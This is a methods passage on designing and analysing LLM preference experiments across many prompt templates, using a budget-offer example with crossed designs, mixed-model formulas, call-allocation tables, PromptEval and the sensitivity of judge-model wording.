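Unless the claim is about one fixed prompt, the templates should represent the ordinary ways of making the offer. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), a critique of claims about GPT-4's abilities, points out that no simple procedure can show that a detail has no influence on a result, so researchers have to judge which details matter. They should record that judgement before running any experiments.

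Messing treats wordings as interchangeable only if they have the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. In the budget experiment, the amounts, the two permitted answers and the consequence of rejection would stay fixed, while verbs, sentence order and layout could vary.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, define such a range explicitly. They had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount of 5 to 15, and wrote 37 variants with the same information, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%". Another 31 variants added a sentence that the researchers considered irrelevant. One added sentence stated that a financial adviser would review the model's answer. That might make a careful person more cautious, so variants like this one belong in a separate analysis.

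Mikaelson and colleagues estimated the sure amount that each model valued as highly as the gamble. With the most variable fifth of the 37 rewordings left out, this amount varied by 0.86 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and by less than 0.01 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value, which is 10 tokens however the question is worded. That stability is little reassurance for the budget proposal, because a model that only maximized the money for its half would accept every offer, so an acceptance rate of 62% means that something else affects its answers.

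Templates also have to differ enough from each other. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had models choose between pairs of names, fictional cities or numbers. They had a model repeatedly paraphrase one question, "Which of these two names do you prefer?", to produce all 50 of their wordings. Wordings produced this way may be too similar to each other, and some can still change the question's meaning. One paraphrase changed the question to which option the model "would put first", and the model overwhelmingly chose whichever came first alphabetically or on the number line.

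In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 variants of one instruction and kept 100 after deleting those that were too similar. To produce twenty budget templates, several people could each write a few without seeing the others' versions.

The researcher should fix the list of templates before seeing any results. Suppose the proposer makes no difference, but each template's measured contrast has a typical error of 6.1 points. A researcher who tries ten templates and reports only the largest contrast in the expected direction will report about 9 points on average, because the highest of ten random draws lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Messing applies the same calculation to developers who submit many versions of a model to a leaderboard and publish only the best score. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large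 language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends preregistering which comparisons count, including those across prompt variants and across the scripts that read the answers.

### Crossing templates with conditions

In a crossed design, every template appears in every condition, so each wording of the offer comes from a human in one condition and an AI in another. Using several phrases for each kind of proposer, such as "a person" and "a manager" for a human, would keep the result from depending on one label.

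Half of the calls for each template and condition should list ACCEPT first. Blumer and colleagues ran 200 pairs in both orders with all 50 wordings, which gave 20,000 comparisons for each model and type of item. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini chose it 51%. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to choose the first option more often when the wording was phrased as a command.

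Twenty templates, two proposers, two orders and 25 calls for each combination make 2,000 calls, or 1,000 per condition.

### Analysing the budget experiment

Suppose a smaller version has ten templates, with 100 calls per template in each condition, and gives these acceptance rates:

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proposer (%) | 60 | 47 | 58 | 70 | 63 | 55 | 57 | 41 | 72 | 57 | 58.0 |
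| AI proposer (%) | 52 | 26 | 56 | 55 | 51 | 31 | 60 | 31 | 53 | 51 | 46.6 |
| Difference (points) | 8 | 21 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 24 | −3 | 10 | 19 | 6 | 11.4 |

The simplest sound analysis is to treat the ten differences as the data. Their standard deviation is 8.6 points, so the standard error of their mean is 8.6/√10, or 2.7 points. With only ten templates, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, which gives 11.4 plus or minus 6.1 points. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give plus or minus 4.3 points.

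The same figures give an estimate of the interaction. The differences have a variance of about 73, and chance in the individual answers accounts for about 47 of that. The remaining 26 comes from the interaction in the two conditions combined, so each condition contributes about 13, which is a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

The researcher can test significance with the sign-flipping method that Helm and Priebe propose. Of the 1,024 possible sign patterns, 6 give an average at least as far from zero as 11.4, so the p-value is 0.006.

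A mixed model estimates all of this together and can also handle answer order and unequal numbers of calls:

log-odds of acceptance = a + b × AI + c × order + u + v × AI

Here AI is 1 for an AI proposer and 0 for a human one. The average effect of the proposer is b. Each template has its own u, which shifts both conditions, and its own v, which changes the effect of the proposer. Because templates are a random factor here, the uncertainty in b covers wordings outside the experiment. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics language R, the formula is:

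`accept ~ proposer + order + (1 + proposer | template)`

A common shortcut is to include only `(1 | template)`. This lets the acceptance rate vary by template but assumes that the proposer's effect is the same in every template, so the interval shrinks back to about ±4.3 points. Messing treats prompt wordings as random but the model and temperature as fixed, because researchers usually choose the model and temperature deliberately and don't want to generalize beyond them.

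### Spending 1,000 calls per condition

Suppose both rates are about 50%, the template effect has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the interaction has one of 4. With 1,000 calls, sampling error has a variance of 2.5. For V templates that share the calls equally:

error of a rate = √((100 + 16)/V + 2.5)

error of a contrast = √(2 × 16/V + 2 × 2.5)

| Templates × calls, per condition | Error of a rate | Error of a contrast | 95% margin for the contrast |
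|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 10.9 points | 6.1 points | Impossible to estimate from the data |
| 1 × 10,000 | 10.8 | 5.7 | Impossible to estimate from the data |
| 5 × 200 | 5.1 | 3.4 | ±9.4 |
| 10 × 100 | 3.8 | 2.9 | ±6.5 |
| 20 × 50 | 2.9 | 2.6 | ±5.4 |
| 100 × 10 | 1.9 | 2.3 | ±4.6 |

Making ten times as many calls to one template barely reduces either error, because it shrinks only the sampling part. Spreading the original 1,000 calls over twenty templates leaves the sampling part unchanged and divides the rest by twenty. For the contrast, most of the gain comes from the first ten or twenty templates. After that, sampling error dominates, so adding calls helps more than adding templates.

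*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of how often a prompt led to a failure settled after about 20 to 50 samples. Helm and Priebe simulated eight ways of dividing calls among simulated shoppers, wordings and repeats. In nearly every setting, using most of the calls to test different wordings gave the best chance of detecting an effect. In Messing's MMLU data, where wording mattered little, it was best to use calls on new questions first and add new prompts only once the questions ran out. To draw conclusions about offers in general, an experimenter should likewise vary the amounts as well as the wording.

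The formulas assume that the templates' effects are independent. If all twenty templates were close paraphrases of one sentence and their effects had a correlation of 0.5, the shared half of the variance would not average out. The true errors would be about 8.0 points for the rate and 4.7 for the contrast, and the twenty templates would estimate the rate only about as precisely as two independent ones. The problem would not be visible in the data, because close paraphrases also produce similar results, so the calculated error of the rate would be only 2.3 points.

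Combining prompt parts can also make the number of templates seem larger than it effectively is. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) combined 3 general instructions with 10 data formats to make 30 prompts. If most of the variation comes from the instructions, we learn little more from the 30 prompts than we would from 3.

### Estimating many templates from few calls

Crossing is cheap for one question, but running MMLU's 14,000 or so questions with 100 templates would take 1.4 million calls per model. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues introduced, estimates the results for all the templates from a small share of these calls:

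1. Pick combinations of template and question so that each template gets about the same number of questions, and each question about the same number of templates.
2. Fit a model in which template i has a score θᵢ and question j has a difficulty βⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).
3. Use the fitted model to predict the combinations that nobody ran, and average the observed and predicted results for each template.
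4. Report how the averages vary across templates, for example the median and the 5th percentile.

If a question has a difficulty of 0.2, the language model answers it correctly 69% of the time with a template that has a score of 1.0, and 55% of the time with one that has a score of 0.4. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in place of pupils. More elaborate versions predict a template's score from its text. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the spread of performance across 100 templates with as many calls as two ordinary evaluations. Estimating extreme percentiles took more calls than estimating the median.

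A researcher could adapt the method to preferences by recording acceptance instead of correctness and using many offers as the questions. With only one offer, there would be no data from other offers to fit the model. The basic version also can't test whether a contrast survives rewording. If the human and AI versions of an offer count as two questions, the gap in log-odds between them is the difference between their values of β, which is the same for every template. The predicted results would therefore show a perfectly stable contrast even if the real one varied. To avoid this, the researcher has to add a template-by-condition term and run every template in both conditions.

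Later work extends parts of this approach. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) uses the PromptEval data to calculate intervals for the ranks of 15 models. Its main analysis averages over the 100 prompts, but the same framework can show how each model varies across them. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) chooses each new call based on the answers so far. It is closer to a decision experiment because it estimates rates of behaviour, but its prompts are separate benchmark tasks, not paraphrases. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses generalisability theory to estimate how reliability grows with the number of prompts and models. One of its three kinds of prompt elicits step-by-step reasoning, a difference Messing would exclude from a set of paraphrases.

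These methods save calls when there are many questions. For twenty templates and one budget proposal, running every combination is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

### When a model grades the answers

If replies are free text, researchers often have a second model sort them, and the wording of that model's instructions may also affect the results. Mahajan and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o-mini to sort replies into four types, so their counts of neutral answers could depend on how they described those types in its prompt.

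*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) tested five wordings of each judging instruction in 825 combinations of dataset, task, judge model and wording. When judges graded the same answers again with unchanged instructions, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.89. Across wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the breakdown by task, and the paper also gives an overall figure of 0.24. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. In yes-or-no tasks, the original wording matched the majority verdict of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. If replies are being sorted into acceptances and rejections and the other 5% all change in the same direction, the acceptance rate would move by 5 points.

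Researchers should store the replies and grade each one with several judge wordings, which needs no new calls to the tested model. They can then treat judge wording as another random factor in the analysis. They should also hide the proposer's identity from the judge. Otherwise the judge might grade "I could live with that" as acceptance when the proposer is human and as reluctance when it is an AI, and this error would not cancel out when the two conditions are compared.

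*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* favours keeping a verdict only when more than half of the wordings agree. On one dataset, these verdicts correlated at 0.63 with human scores, compared with 0.54 for the average across all five wordings. But in tasks with more than two possible scores, only 59% of cases had such a majority. When the researchers used the average for the remaining cases, the advantage disappeared on two of the three datasets, so much of the improvement seems to come from dropping hard cases. In the budget experiment, the majority rule would remove hedged replies and change what the acceptance rate measures, so averaging is safer.

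*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests judges only with typos, line breaks and synonyms, because it treats a full rewording as a new instrument. This restriction makes sense for a judge whose instructions will never change. But a general claim about acceptance is not about one particular judging instruction, so for that claim, a difference in results between two reasonable instructions is measurement error.

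The choice of judge model can matter more than the wording. It accounted for 43.8% of the variance in Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark. Messing projected that using three judge models and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the cost, would reduce it by only another 5%.

### What to report

*GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) asks researchers to publish their prompts in full, along with the settings and the date they used a proprietary model. For a multi-template experiment, the full prompts include the system prompt, every template with its slots marked, the words that fill the slots, and any judging instructions. A table of rates by template and condition, like the one above, lets readers redo the analysis.

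The standard deviation across templates summarizes the spread in rates better than the range does, because the range grows with the number of templates. If the rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, they will typically span about 31 points across ten templates and about 45 across fifty, even though the model is equally sensitive to wording in both cases.

Researchers also need to count refusals and unreadable replies for each template and condition. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does this for two matched prompts, testing the change in unanswered items separately from the change in scores. Researchers can also report the lowest and highest acceptance rates possible if every reply had been clear. If 100 replies contain 60 acceptances, 30 rejections and 10 that fit neither, the acceptance rate among usable answers is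 66.7%, but it could have been anywhere from 60% to 70% if the other ten had been clear.

Researchers should report the contrast in both percentage points and log-odds, because it can be consistent across templates on one scale and vary on the other. In the ten-template example, the average rates of 58.0% and 46.6% differ by 11.4 percentage points, or 0.46 in log-odds (an odds ratio of about 1.6).

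### Reading a single-template paper

When a paper uses only one template, readers can borrow an estimate of wording error from elsewhere. With the spreads assumed for the budget question and 1,000 calls per condition, we could be confident which answer the model prefers across wordings only if the rate were above about 71% or below about 29%. We could be confident of a contrast's direction only if it exceeded about 12 points.

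| Claim | Does one template support it? | Smallest added check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rate: "accepts 62% of offers" | Yes for that exact prompt, but not for the question in general | Divide the same calls among ten templates and report the mean and standard deviation |
| Majority preference: "usually accepts" | Only if the rate is far from 50% | Run five independently written templates, with both answer orders, and see whether any crosses 50% |
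| Direction of an effect: "accepts fewer offers from AI agents" | Often, if the contrast is large and the labels for the conditions are fair | Run both conditions in six templates. If there were no effect, all six would agree in direction only about 3% of the time |
| Size of an effect: "12 points fewer" | No, except as a rough guide | Cross ten to twenty templates with both conditions and report points and log-odds |
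| Ranking of models: "A accepts more than B" | Only if the gap is wide | Run the closest competitors on five or more shared templates and count how often their order changes |

A check for the effects of prompt wording can be small. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) kept the same trained models and repeated only the evaluation, using the original template and four others. The main pattern, in which training amplified certain values, held under several templates, although the scores depended somewhat on the wording. These results support the paper's claim about the direction of the change more than any exact score.

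An estimate of how much the wording matters can be far off if it comes from an experiment that measured something else. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* found that prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. A pilot with the actual question, run before the main experiment, is more reliable. Six templates with 50 calls in each of two conditions take 600 calls, which is enough for a rough estimate.
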